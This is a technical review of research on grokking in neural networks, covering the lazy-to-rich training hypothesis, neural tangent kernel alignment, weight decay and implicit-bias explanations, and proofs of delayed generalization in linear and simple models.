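Weight norm can't be the general cause of grokking, because networks can grok while it rises and penalties on other properties can produce the same delay. Truong and colleagues suggest that the two sides can be reconciled if the norm controls the delay only where it sets the scale of the network's function. This fits their results with and without layer normalization, but it doesn't explain why Kumar's simple network, trained without weight decay, eventually generalized at a higher norm.

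In some networks without layer normalization, the weight norm does affect when grokking happens under weight decay. A larger norm delays grokking, and the clamping experiment shows that this effect is causal for modular addition. But the delay is not simply the time the norm takes to shrink, since a network already at its usual final norm still had a delay of about 4,000 steps.

For networks initialized with enlarged weights on MNIST and similar data, the norm is better understood as a proxy. Changing the output scale removed the delay without changing the initial norm, so the delay probably depends on how the network's scale affects its early learning. The ratio of update size to parameter size is another possible explanation for the delay in the clamped networks, though an eightfold change in learning rate altered that delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

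None of this is evidence against competing circuits. The theory of circuit efficiency also predicts a falling norm under weight decay, and it could account for the clamped networks too. At a fixed norm, a more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and a lower loss, so training would favor it. The rising-norm networks are harder for both explanations, because their generalizing solution has a larger norm than the solution before it.

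## The shift from lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues argue that a large initial weight norm and a large output scale delay generalization for the same reason. Both make early training lazy, meaning that the network fits its training data while barely changing the internal features it had at initialization. On their account, the network generalizes only after it has changed those features to suit the task, which is called rich training.

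### Learning with fixed features

A network's output $f(w,x)$ depends on its parameters $w$ and its input $x$. While the parameters stay close to their initial values $w_0$, a first-order approximation describes the output well:

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The entries of the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ measure how strongly the output on $x$ responds to a small change in each parameter. They act as features of $x$, and they come from the random initialization. In lazy training the linear approximation stays accurate throughout, so training only changes the weight on each feature. The output can still be a complicated function of $x$, since it is linear only in the parameters.

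Suppose the network takes one gradient step on a training example $x'$ with label $y'$, using half the squared error as its loss and a learning rate $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$. The output on any other input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\,K(x,x')\,\big(f(x')-y'\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x').$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. When $K(x,x')$ is large, correcting the answer on $x'$ also shifts the answer on $x$. In lazy training $K$ stays fixed, so the initialization determines how every training example affects every unseen input. If those effects don't match the rule behind the task, the network can fit all its training data and still get new inputs wrong.

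For a training set of $P$ examples, $K$ is a $P \times P$ matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the examples that shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A lazy network learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly, and generalizes well from few examples only when the labels $y$ consist mostly of such patterns. Kumar's team measures this alignment by $y^\top K y$, normalized for the magnitudes of $K$ and $y$.

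### How scale makes a network lazy

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a very small model to show why large weights keep features fixed. It has two layers, one input and one output:

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_i b_i .$$

The target is $Sx$, so the network only has to learn the slope $S$. The gradient with respect to $a_i$ is $b_i x/Z$, so each layer's weights serve as features for the other layer. The network is lazy if it can reach the right slope with hardly any change in its weights.

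Let $\Sigma_0$ be the initial size of the weights, defined as the sum of $(a_i^2+b_i^2)/2$ divided by $Z$. Take the simplest case, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ start with equal magnitudes and half the pairs have a positive product, so the initial output is zero. Training multiplies the weights in the positive pairs by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and divides the weights in the negative pairs by the same number. At the end of training,

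$$\gamma=\frac{S}{\Sigma_0}+\sqrt{1+\Big(\frac{S}{\Sigma_0}\Big)^2}.$$

Everything therefore depends on $\Sigma_0/S$, which Nam and colleagues call the weight-to-target ratio.

| Weight-to-target ratio | Weights in positive pairs | Weights in negative pairs | Kernel at the end, relative to the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | × 1.05 | × 0.95 | 1.005 |
| 1 | × 1.55 | × 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | × 4.48 | × 0.22 | 10.05 |

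At a ratio of 10, every weight changes by about 5% and the kernel by half a percent. At a ratio of 0.1, the useful pairs grow more than fourfold and the others nearly vanish. Larger weights in one layer speed up learning in the other, so a useful pair grows faster as it gets larger. This takes effect only if the target is far enough away that the weights have to change a lot.

Enlarging the target lowers the ratio, as does shrinking the inputs, the initial weights or the output. According to Nam's team, any of these changes should shorten the delay, and grokking is a special case of a badly initialized network that starts out lazy. The toy model can't show the delay itself because it has only one input dimension. One training example fixes the slope, so a model that fits the data can't fail on new inputs.

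The relative size of the layers' weights matters too. If one layer's weights are much larger than the other's, they receive only small gradients and stay almost fixed. Nam and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Kunin and others reduced the initial variance of a one-layer transformer's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols. Although the embeddings made up less than 6% of the parameters, the transformer then grokked modular arithmetic much sooner.

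### A network that has to learn a quadratic

Kumar and colleagues worked out their hypothesis in a two-layer network of $N$ units, trained with squared error and plain gradient descent, without weight decay:

$$f(w,x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2,\qquad y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta_\star\cdot x)^2 .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the output scale, not the weight decay strength it denoted earlier, and $\epsilon$ sets how nonlinear the units are. The input has $D$ independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance $1/D$. The target $y$ squares the input's projection onto a single direction, $\beta_\star$, so a linear function of the input doesn't help predict it.

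Two averages over the units contain all the information about what the network computes. One is the mean weight vector $\bar w$, and the other is the matrix $M$, the average of $w_i w_i^\top$. Substituting them gives

$$f=\alpha\,\bar w\cdot x+\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\,x^\top M x .$$

The network matches the target when $\bar w=0$ and $M=\beta_\star\beta_\star^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$. Generalizing therefore requires its linear part to vanish and its quadratic part to align with $\beta_\star$.

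The kernel follows from the gradient for unit $i$, which is proportional to $(1+\epsilon\,w_i\cdot x)\,x$. Multiplying two such gradients and averaging over the units gives, up to a constant,

$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'\left[1+\epsilon\,\bar w\cdot(x+x')+\epsilon^2\,x^\top M x'\right].$$

In a wide network at initialization, $\bar w$ is close to zero and $M$ is close to the identity matrix, so the kernel reduces to $x\cdot x'+\epsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$. No direction is special in this kernel, and $\beta_\star$ doesn't appear in it.

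The initial kernel's eigenvalue is $1/D$ for linear functions of the input and $2\epsilon^2/D^2$ for quadratic functions that separate one direction from another. The second formula follows the derivation in the paper's appendix; the main text omits the square on $\epsilon$. With $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.00005, so a lazy network corrects linear errors 200 times as fast as these quadratic ones, although the target has no linear part.

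These eigenvalues also determine how much data a lazy network needs. There are 5,050 different squares and products of 100 coordinates, and the initial kernel doesn't favor the few that make up the target. Kernel regression therefore needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, or about 10,000, to identify them. A network that can change its features only has to find the direction $\beta_\star$, which consists of 100 numbers. According to theoretical work on such networks, this takes on the order of $D$ examples. With between roughly 100 and 10,000 examples, the network can generalize if it learns features but not if it stays lazy. Kumar's team expected to find grokking in this range.

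### The three parts of the test loss

Because $\bar w$ and $M$ determine the network's output, the expected squared error on new inputs splits exactly into three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\frac14\left(\frac{|\beta_\star|^2}{D}-\frac{\alpha\epsilon}{D}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,M\right)^2+\frac{1}{2D^2}\left\lVert\alpha\epsilon M-\beta_\star\beta_\star^\top\right\rVert_F^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{D}\,|\bar w|^2 .$$

The first term is large when the quadratic part of the network has the wrong overall size, and the second is large when that part points in the wrong directions. The third is the error added by any linear component.

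Kumar and colleagues tracked the terms during a run that grokked. The linear term grew first because some linear functions happen to correlate with the labels in a finite training set, and the initial kernel strongly favors linear functions. Training loss fell while test loss rose. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with $\beta_\star$, the misalignment term and the linear component shrank, and test loss fell.

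Feature learning is self-reinforcing. A unit whose weights are already partly aligned with $\beta_\star$ responds more strongly to inputs along that direction, so it receives a larger gradient there. This aligns $M$, and through it the kernel, more closely with $\beta_\star$, which makes the target easier to learn. This explains how test loss can fall quickly after a long delay without a second mechanism inside the network.

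Kumar's team concludes that a network groks under three conditions. Its initial kernel must align poorly with the labels. The training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough that training loss and test loss can diverge. Training must also start in the lazy regime. They saw the same behavior when they also trained the second layer, and when they replaced the quadratic target with higher-degree polynomials or functions of several directions.

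### Changing laziness and alignment

In the polynomial task, the delay grew steadily as Kumar and colleagues raised $\alpha$ with $\epsilon$ fixed, and a small $\alpha$ removed it. At a very large $\alpha$, the network remained a kernel method and ended with a poor test loss. The formula for $f$ shows why. For large $\alpha$, they subtract the network's initial output from its predictions, so the change in $M$ needed to fit the target is $\beta_\star\beta_\star^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$. This change is inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so when $\alpha$ is very large the kernel barely changes.

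They also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. With squared error and plain gradient descent, the output of a scaled network changes $\alpha^2$ times as fast at first, and this division cancels the effect. Without it, a sweep of $\alpha$ would compare networks that fit their training data at very different speeds.

Reducing $\epsilon$ makes the initial kernel worse suited to the quadratic target. The test loss fell almost at once when $\epsilon$ was large and later when it was small, but the networks with small $\epsilon$ finished with the lower test loss. For a nearly lazy network, the squared distance the weights must travel to fit the data is about $y^\top K^{-1}y$, which is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors of the kernel $K$ with small eigenvalues. Fitting a badly aligned task therefore moves the weights far enough to break the linear approximation, and the network has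 to learn features. Lowering $\epsilon$ thus makes training less lazy as well as worsening the alignment, so it does not test the effect of alignment alone.

In a second test of alignment, Kumar's team kept $\epsilon$ fixed and added a small multiple of the final solution to the random initial weights, so that they started slightly closer to it. Even a small addition removed the early rise in test loss.

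They then replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel, numbered from the largest eigenvalue down. With eigenvector 1 as the labels, training and test loss fell together. With eigenvector 70 the network grokked, and with eigenvector 100 it never generalized from the data it had. This experiment is more general than the polynomial one because it shows how to produce grokking on any set of inputs, by choosing labels that the initial kernel is poorly suited to but that the network can still learn from the available data.

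The amount of data had the expected effect. On the polynomial task, a network trained on 50 examples kept its linear component and did worse than chance on new inputs. With 120 examples, the linear component rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, the linear component stayed small throughout, and the network generalized without a delay. More data also helped with some of the harder eigenvector labels, but not those at the very bottom of the list. Kumar and colleagues don't derive the dataset size at which the behavior changes.

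### Enlarged starts, reconsidered

In a two-layer network, multiplying all the initial weights by $\sigma$ multiplies the output by roughly $\sigma^2$. Kumar's team found that laziness depended on the product $\sigma^2\alpha$. Tripling the initial weights should therefore have about the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by nine, and dividing $\alpha$ by nine can offset the larger weights. Both the relative change in the parameters and the final test loss followed this rule in the polynomial task.

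They reinterpret *Omnigrok* on this basis. In their MNIST runs with enlarged initial weights, the delay disappeared at $\alpha=0.0001$. Nam and colleagues ran a similar check on a four-layer network with 512 units per layer, trained on 1,000 digits from initial weights five times the usual size. They lowered the weight-to-target ratio in four ways, each of which removed or shortened the delay. Two of these, enlarging the targets and shrinking the inputs, change neither the weights nor the output multiplier, so the result is hard to attribute to the weight norm.

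Measurements inside these MNIST networks fit the hypothesis less well. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated each network into its final linear layer, the readout, and everything before it, the encoder. At many points in training, they fitted a fresh linear classifier to the encoder's output to test how accurate a well-chosen readout could be. This classifier became less accurate during the wait before generalization, which suggests that the features got worse, whereas a lazy network should keep its features roughly unchanged. The delay disappeared when the team used ordinary initial weights and the full training set. They call the delayed generalization on MNIST spurious grokking, an artifact of an unusual training recipe.

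The student–teacher task is even weaker evidence. Raising $\alpha$ made the late jump in accuracy more pronounced, and lowering it removed the jump. But an answer counted as correct if it came within 0.001 of the teacher's, and with a different tolerance the jump can disappear. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues show that training and test loss on this task fall together throughout. So in this task $\alpha$ may have affected only the point at which a steadily falling error crossed an arbitrary threshold.

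### Modular addition and the transformer

In modular addition, the kernel is badly aligned with the task, which may be why the task produces grokking without enlarged initial weights. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that a two-layer network with quadratic units, trained in the kernel regime, can fit the training pairs but fails on the rest unless the training set contains nearly all possible pairs. In the paper's experiments, early training resembled kernel learning, and the kernel kept changing considerably after the network had overfitted.

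Kumar's team also varied $\alpha$ in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which trains with cross-entropy loss and AdamW. The delay shrank as they lowered $\alpha$ and was gone at $\alpha=0.15$. In another experiment, $\alpha=0.5$ and a weight decay of 1 gave a long delay. Raising the weight decay to 5 eliminated the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. They interpret this as weight decay pushing the network out of the lazy regime and a larger output scale keeping it there.

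Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, object to how such experiments adjust the learning rate. Dividing it by $\alpha^2$ is right for squared error and plain gradient descent. But Adam and AdamW rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant that multiplies all the gradients largely cancels out, and the size of a parameter update hardly depends on $\alpha$ early in training. With these optimizers, dividing the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ makes networks with a small $\alpha$ take much larger steps. Common implementations of AdamW also multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so the decay per step grows by the same factor.

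At $\alpha=0.15$, the rule makes both the learning rate and the decay per step about 44 times as large. Either change is known to shorten the delay in this transformer. The experiment with weight decay runs into the same trouble if Kumar's team applied the rule there, as Singh and colleagues take them to have done:

| Weight decay | Output scale α | Learning rate under the rule | Decay per step, relative to the first run | Delay |
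| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 times the base rate | 1 | Long |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 times the base rate | 5 | None |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.51 times the base rate | 0.64 | Long |

Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 divides the learning rate by 7.8, so the weights decay less per step despite the fivefold increase in weight decay. Decay per step alone would then explain all three outcomes, without any role for laziness.

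Singh's team repeated the sweep of $\alpha$ on addition modulo 113 with the learning rate fixed at 0.001. The trend reversed, and networks with a larger $\alpha$ generalized sooner. They suggest that $\alpha$ acts here as a softmax temperature, because multiplying the logits makes the network's probabilities more extreme and so changes the gradients.

That comparison is also confounded. With AdamW and a fixed learning rate, the parameters move equally far at every $\alpha$, so the network's output changes at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. This may be part of the reason that networks with a larger $\alpha$ generalize earlier. Equalizing the output's initial speed would require dividing the learning rate by $\alpha$ rather than $\alpha^2$, and setting the weight decay separately to keep the decay per step the same. The transformer results show that the output scale affects the delay, but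 they can't establish that it does so through laziness until someone runs that experiment.

The transformer also does not fit its training data as a lazy network would. Kumar and colleagues compared it with its own linear approximation and found that the two loss curves diverged early, so its memorizing phase is a kernel fit only briefly, if at all. The network still went on to grok. They attribute the early divergence to weight decay and note that the weight norm rises sharply at about the same time. They conclude that the shift from lazy to rich training is a "sufficient but not necessary mechanism" for delayed feature learning. This is a substantial concession, since this transformer on modular addition is the standard example of grokking.

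### Features that change before the jump

If a network stays lazy until it generalizes, its features should stay nearly constant until then. Chou and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, on composing permutations of five objects, and on the parity of three bits hidden among 40. For each network they calculated a critical dimension. Roughly, this is the smallest number of random directions they could project the encoder's output onto and still have at least an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. A lower value means the classes are easier to separate.

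The critical dimension fell gradually in every task. Depending on the task and the type of network, about 20–80% of the total drop on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples, the share was about 5–50%. These shares include the period when the network was still fitting its training data, so not all of the early drop happened during the delay between fitting that data and the rise in test accuracy. A 5% share on test examples is close to what a lazy start would produce, but 50% is clearly inconsistent with one.

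Singh and colleagues also found continuous change in their transformer. They tracked the effective rank of its final representation of the training examples, which is roughly the number of independent directions the representation uses. Because this rank changed throughout training, they infer that the network was in the rich regime all along. They limit the claim to transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers.

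These measurements are evidence against a sudden switch from fixed to changing features, but slow feature learning could still be the cause of the delay. Chou's team concludes that it is. In their account, the readout adapts to the training examples faster than the encoder improves, so the network fits its training data before its representation is good enough for new inputs.

They support this with the NTK of the readout alone. Before generalization, the kernel matched the labels much better on training examples than on test examples. In a network that composed permutations, this gap peaked when training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank to almost nothing as the network generalized. The gap was much smaller in comparison networks that didn't grok. Like the stricter version of Kumar's hypothesis, this explanation doesn't need competition between circuits, though it does need two parts of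 one network to learn at different speeds.

### What moves the features after the fit

A lazy network that fitted its data perfectly under squared error would have a gradient of zero. Without weight decay, its parameters would stop changing and it would never learn better features.

In the networks without weight decay, the remaining training error moves the weights away from their starting point. In the run on addition modulo 23, where the weight norm rises, training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 epochs, but the training loss was still around 0.06. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe this early fit as imperfect memorization. The training loss continued to fall toward zero, and test loss dropped below 0.06 at about 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, as test accuracy rose. Under cross-entropy, some gradient always remains to keep the weights moving, apart from the effects of rounding.

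Weight decay also pushes a network out of lazy training. To stay lazy, a network has to move its weights in a coordinated way that leaves the neural tangent kernel (NTK) unchanged, but weight decay shrinks every weight regardless of its role. Kumar's team cites a 2020 proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that the NTK keeps evolving under weight decay, at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay.

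None of this predicts how long the network should take to learn the features it needs. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a recent preprint, argues that earlier work left open what drives feature learning after memorization. It derives a waiting time inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. In its equations, the training error that remains after the network fits the training data strengthens the features relevant to the task, while weight decay weakens them, so too much decay prevents generalization. The theory assumes squared-error loss and weight decay, so it does not cover networks that grok without weight decay.

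## Delayed generalization proved in linear and other simple models

Several teams have proved delayed generalization in models simple enough to analyze mathematically, some of which have no features to learn. In many of the models, the delay comes from a change in implicit bias, that is, in which of the perfectly fitting solutions training tends to reach.

### Two parameters and one training example

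Take the model $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ and suppose the correct answer is always $x_1$. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. Every model with $\theta_1=1$ fits it perfectly, whatever the value of $\theta_2$. With half the squared error as the loss, a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each training step makes the changes

$$\theta_1\leftarrow\theta_1-\eta(\theta_1-1)-\eta\lambda\theta_1,\qquad \theta_2\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_2 .$$

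Without weight decay, $\theta_2$ never changes. A model that starts at (0, 1) ends at (1, 1), the perfect fit closest to its starting point, and predicts 2 instead of 1 for the new input (1, 1). A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 0) and predicts every new input correctly. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared error always has this bias toward the nearest perfect fit.

Weight decay adds a slower bias toward fits with a small norm. With $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda=0.001$ and starting at (0, 1), the training error almost vanishes within 100 steps, but $\theta_2$ is still 0.99 and takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 0.1. The model then generalizes, although its features have not changed and $\theta_1$ has hardly moved since step 100.

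A small norm helps here only because the true value of $\theta_2$ is zero. If the correct answer were $x_1+x_2$, the same run would generalize within 100 steps, and weight decay would then slowly ruin the solution.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm of the weights. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it can show all the stages of grokking: an early fit to the training data, a long period of poor generalization, and eventually an arbitrarily small test error. They know of no earlier proof that covers every stage.

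Their model has $m$ parameters and $n < m$ training examples, which determine the parameters in at most $n$ directions. Along such a direction, each step multiplies the distance to the fitted value by $1-\eta(\mu+\lambda)$, where $\mu$ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. The training loss is flat in the remaining directions, of which there are at least $m-n$. Only weight decay changes the parameters there, multiplying their random initial values by $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\mu$, the model fits the training data quickly, but the random initial values in the flat directions decay slowly.

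For Gaussian inputs with variance $1/m$ per coordinate and initial parameters with variance $\nu^2$, Xu and colleagues derive the bounds

$$t_{\text{fit}}\le\frac{\ln(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\mu_{\min}},\qquad t_{\text{gen}}\ge\frac{\ln\!\big((m-n)\nu^2/(8m\epsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error threshold for both training and test loss, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero $\mu$. The default experiment used 100 examples, 1,000 parameters, a learning rate of 1, $\nu^2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. The typical value of $\mu_{\min}$ is then about 0.0047, which gives these times:

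| Weight decay λ | Fits by step | Generalizes no earlier than step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| 0.0001 (default) | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

In the last row, the bounds no longer guarantee any delay. Making the initial variance 100 times larger also lengthens the delay, adding about 500 steps to the bound on fitting and 23,000 to the bound on generalizing. The number of parameters has little effect. The times measured in the experiments followed the same trends as the bounds.

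Halving the number of examples to 50 reduces the fitting time to about 590 steps and leaves the generalization bound near 12,000. The gap widens because the model fits sooner. In the permutation experiments of Power and colleagues, by contrast, less data mainly delayed generalization.

The Gaussian experiments also use an easy test. The correct parameters have a norm of 1 and each input coordinate has a variance of 1/1,000, so a model that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. To pass, a model only needs the effect of its random initialization to fade. The general theorem covers harder targets, provided the training set is large enough for the target's norm. The team also trained both layers of a nonlinear network and found similar trends, but the target there was the zero function.

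The test loss in ridge regression declines smoothly. Xu and colleagues reproduced the familiar plateau by counting an answer as correct if its squared error was below a fixed threshold. The two-parameter model behaves the same way. If answers within 0.1 of the target count as correct, its answer for the input (1, 1) is wrong for about 23,000 steps and then correct, while $\theta_2$ shrinks at a steady rate throughout.

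### Drifting along the set of perfect fits

The perfect fits form a flat set in a linear model, such as the line $\theta_1=1$, but usually a curved one in a nonlinear network. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that training with very weak weight decay still splits into a fast approach to this set and a slow drift along it.

The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For any fixed length of time, the path with weak weight decay of strength $\lambda$ stays close to the path without decay, which ends at a solution where the training loss has zero slope. The decay's pull toward zero becomes noticeable on a time scale of $1/\lambda$. The training loss cancels the part of that pull that points away from the set of solutions. The rest points along the set, where the training loss is flat, so the parameters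 move toward a smaller norm without losing the fit.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that its minimizers near where the fast phase ends form a smooth surface, with the loss rising at a definite rate on all sides. The parameters must also stay bounded when trained without weight decay. This excludes cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly, because the parameters then keep growing. The result doesn't require a large initialization or lazy training.

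Boursier and colleagues illustrated the drift with matrix completion, in which a model sees some cells of a table and has to fill in the rest. The table was a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning it is the sum of three simple patterns, and the model saw half the cells. The model fitted those cells by about time 1, using many more patterns than it needed. The surplus patterns began to fade at about time 100, and by time 10,000 the three that remained matched the true matrix.

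Their theorem concerns only the parameters. The drift improves the test loss only if smaller solutions generalize better on the task, which they describe as a common tendency but don't prove. The theorem also doesn't imply that the improvement is abrupt, since the norm falls gradually over a period of order $1/\lambda$.

### A sharp switch from large initial weights

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), by Lyu, Jin and colleagues, has narrower assumptions and a more precise conclusion. The network must be smooth, which rules out the common rectified-linear units, and homogeneous, meaning that its output grows as a fixed power $\kappa$ of the parameters' scale. The initial parameters are a fixed vector multiplied by a very large number $s$, and the network's output at initialization is zero. The weight decay $\lambda$ is small but not zero.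 The features at initialization must also be rich enough to fit the training data.

Under these assumptions, the network switches from one kind of solution to another at about

$$t\approx\frac{\ln s}{\lambda}.$$

Just before this time, the model's predictions match those of the kernel method defined by its initial features. Just after it, the parameters come close to a solution that the late bias favors. In regression, this solution fits the training data perfectly with a small parameter norm. In classification, it has a large margin, meaning that the correct label has a large lead for a given parameter norm, even on the training example closest to the decision boundary.

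The formula follows from how weight decay shrinks the parameters. Early in training their direction hardly changes, so they stay close to $r=s\,e^{-\lambda t}$ times the fixed vector. Homogeneity multiplies the effect of a small change in direction on the output by $r^\kappa$. With $\kappa=2$ and $r=100$, a change of about one part in 10,000 is enough to fit the data, so the initial features barely change. At $r=10$ the required change is about one part in 100. When $r$ reaches 1, at $t=\ln s/\lambda$, the direction has to change substantially and the linear approximation fails.

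This is the same shrinkage time as in *Omnigrok*, but here the falling norm has the specific effect of ending lazy training. The result also means that a network can behave like a kernel method while its norm falls by a large factor, whereas the usual theory of lazy training assumes that the parameters barely move.

The switch is quick compared with the wait before it. For any fraction $c$, if $s is large enough, the network stays at the kernel solution until $(1-c)\ln s/\lambda$ and comes close to the late solution at some moment before $(1+c)\ln s/\lambda$. For $c=0.1$, this window is 20% of the wait, which can still be many thousands of steps.

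Lyu's team tested the theory on a model whose two biases have exact descriptions:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(u_k^2-v_k^2\right)x_k .$$

The model is a linear classifier with effective weights $w_k=u_k^2-v_k^2$. Early in training, it is biased toward the largest margin for a given sum of squared weights. But weight decay penalizes $u_k^2+v_k^2$. For a given $w_k$, this penalty is smallest when $u_k$ or $v_k$ is zero, and it then equals $|w_k|$. Late in training, the model is therefore biased toward the largest margin for a given sum of the weights' absolute values, which favors solutions with few nonzero weights.

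In the experiment, only 3 of 100,000 input features determined the label, and the classifier had 256 training examples. Up to constants, it needs about $3\times100{,}000$ examples to generalize under the early bias and about $3^2\ln 100{,}000$, or 104, under the late bias. The classifier quickly fitted its training data but failed on new examples, then later jumped to 100% test accuracy.

The team then reversed the effect by generating labels from a rule with a large margin in the first sense but many nonzero weights, and training on 32 examples. The model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but much later its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this misgrokking. It is the nonlinear counterpart of the two-parameter case with $x_1+x_2$ as the answer.

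They also tried matrix completion on a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of the cells visible. When the initial weights are large, the model's initial features are such that learning one cell has no effect on the others, so the kernel solution fills every hidden cell with zero. Training took about 10 steps to fit the visible cells and about a million to fill in the rest. For the team's settings (an initialization scale of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001), the formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is fairly close given that the result is exact only for infinitely large initial weights.

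The theorem does not prove that test accuracy improves. For the late phase, it guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a smallest norm or a largest margin, which may not be optimal. Xu and colleagues therefore don't count it as a proof of grokking. For matrix completion, Lyu's team did prove that training ends near the true matrix if the training data includes enough of its entries, but they did not bound how long this takes.

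### Linear regression without weight decay

Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The networks of Gromov and of Kumar's team are counterexamples. The claim holds at exactly zero loss, but delayed generalization is possible while the training loss is small and still falling.

Delayed generalization can happen in linear regression when the number of training examples is close to the number of input variables. By chance, some combination of inputs then hardly varies across the training set, though it varies normally in new data. Suppose its variance is 0.0001 in the training set and 1 in new data. A parameter error of size 1 in that direction adds 0.0001 to the mean squared training error and 1 to the test error. Gradient descent reduces this parameter error at a rate proportional to the training variance, so the training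 error is close to its minimum long before the model generalizes.

Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai analyzed this kind of setting in *Grokking in Linear Estimators: A Solvable Model that Groks without Understanding* (2024). According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, they used the known distribution of such variances for Gaussian data to calculate the delay, and found that a sharp jump in accuracy can come from how answers are scored. In their model, as in ridge regression, an answer counts as correct if its error is below a threshold. Xu and colleagues object that the analysis is not rigorous and covers only Gaussian data with about as many examples as inputs.

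### A weak signal among nuisance inputs

Gning and Dohmatob, who wrote *Statistical Vignettes*, prove that grokking can occur without weight decay in a classifier that is only slightly more complicated. Each input contains a core feature, equal to the label (1 or −1) times a small number $\varepsilon$, and $d$ nuisance features of pure noise. The model is

$$f(x)=uv\,x_{\text{core}}+w\cdot x_{\text{noise}},$$

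and training minimizes squared error on $n$ examples. Let $\theta=\varepsilon uv$ be the contribution of the core feature, which should end at 1.

The nuisance weights adjust quickly. In a finite sample the noise happens to correlate with the labels, and with $d$ close to $n$ it can account for most of them, so training accuracy soon becomes high. The core feature is weak, so $\theta$ grows slowly. It follows an S-shaped logistic curve on a time scale of

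$$\ell=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{n-d}{n}.$$

With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\rho$ is 0.1 and $\ell$ is 500. If $\theta$ starts at 0.01, the theory predicts 95% test accuracy after about 3,100 units of time. A stronger signal or a larger initial $\theta$ shortens this time.

As $\theta$ grows, the nuisance weights have less left to fit and shrink toward $(1-\theta)\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the best fit from noise alone. Test accuracy reaches 95% only when $\theta$ is large enough relative to the remaining nuisance weights. At $\rho=0.1$, $\theta$ must reach 0.83. With 395 nuisance features, $\hat w$ is so large that $\theta$ must reach 0.94.

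That second case is close to the interpolation edge, where there are just enough nuisance features to fit every label. Near the edge, $\ell$ is longer, and the theory adds a further delay of $\tfrac12\ell\ln(1/\rho)$ between learning most of the core feature and generalizing. For 395 features, this delay is about $2.2\,\ell$. Beyond the edge, where there are more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance features fit every label, so no error is left to make $\theta$ grow, and without weight decay the model stays near chance.

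Weight decay hinders generalization in this model. Because the core feature is weak, $u$ and $v$ have to be large to use it, and decay penalizes large values heavily. In the example with $\rho=0.1$, any decay above about 0.00017 prevents the model from reaching 95%, and decay below that threshold still lengthens the delay. In ridge regression, by contrast, decay shortens the delay, and without decay the delay never ends.

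### Slow margins in classification

After a classifier has fitted its data, the remaining gradient of cross-entropy and similar losses slowly increases the margin if there is no weight decay. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) describes how this can delay generalization in a linear classifier $w\cdot x+b$ trained by plain gradient descent.

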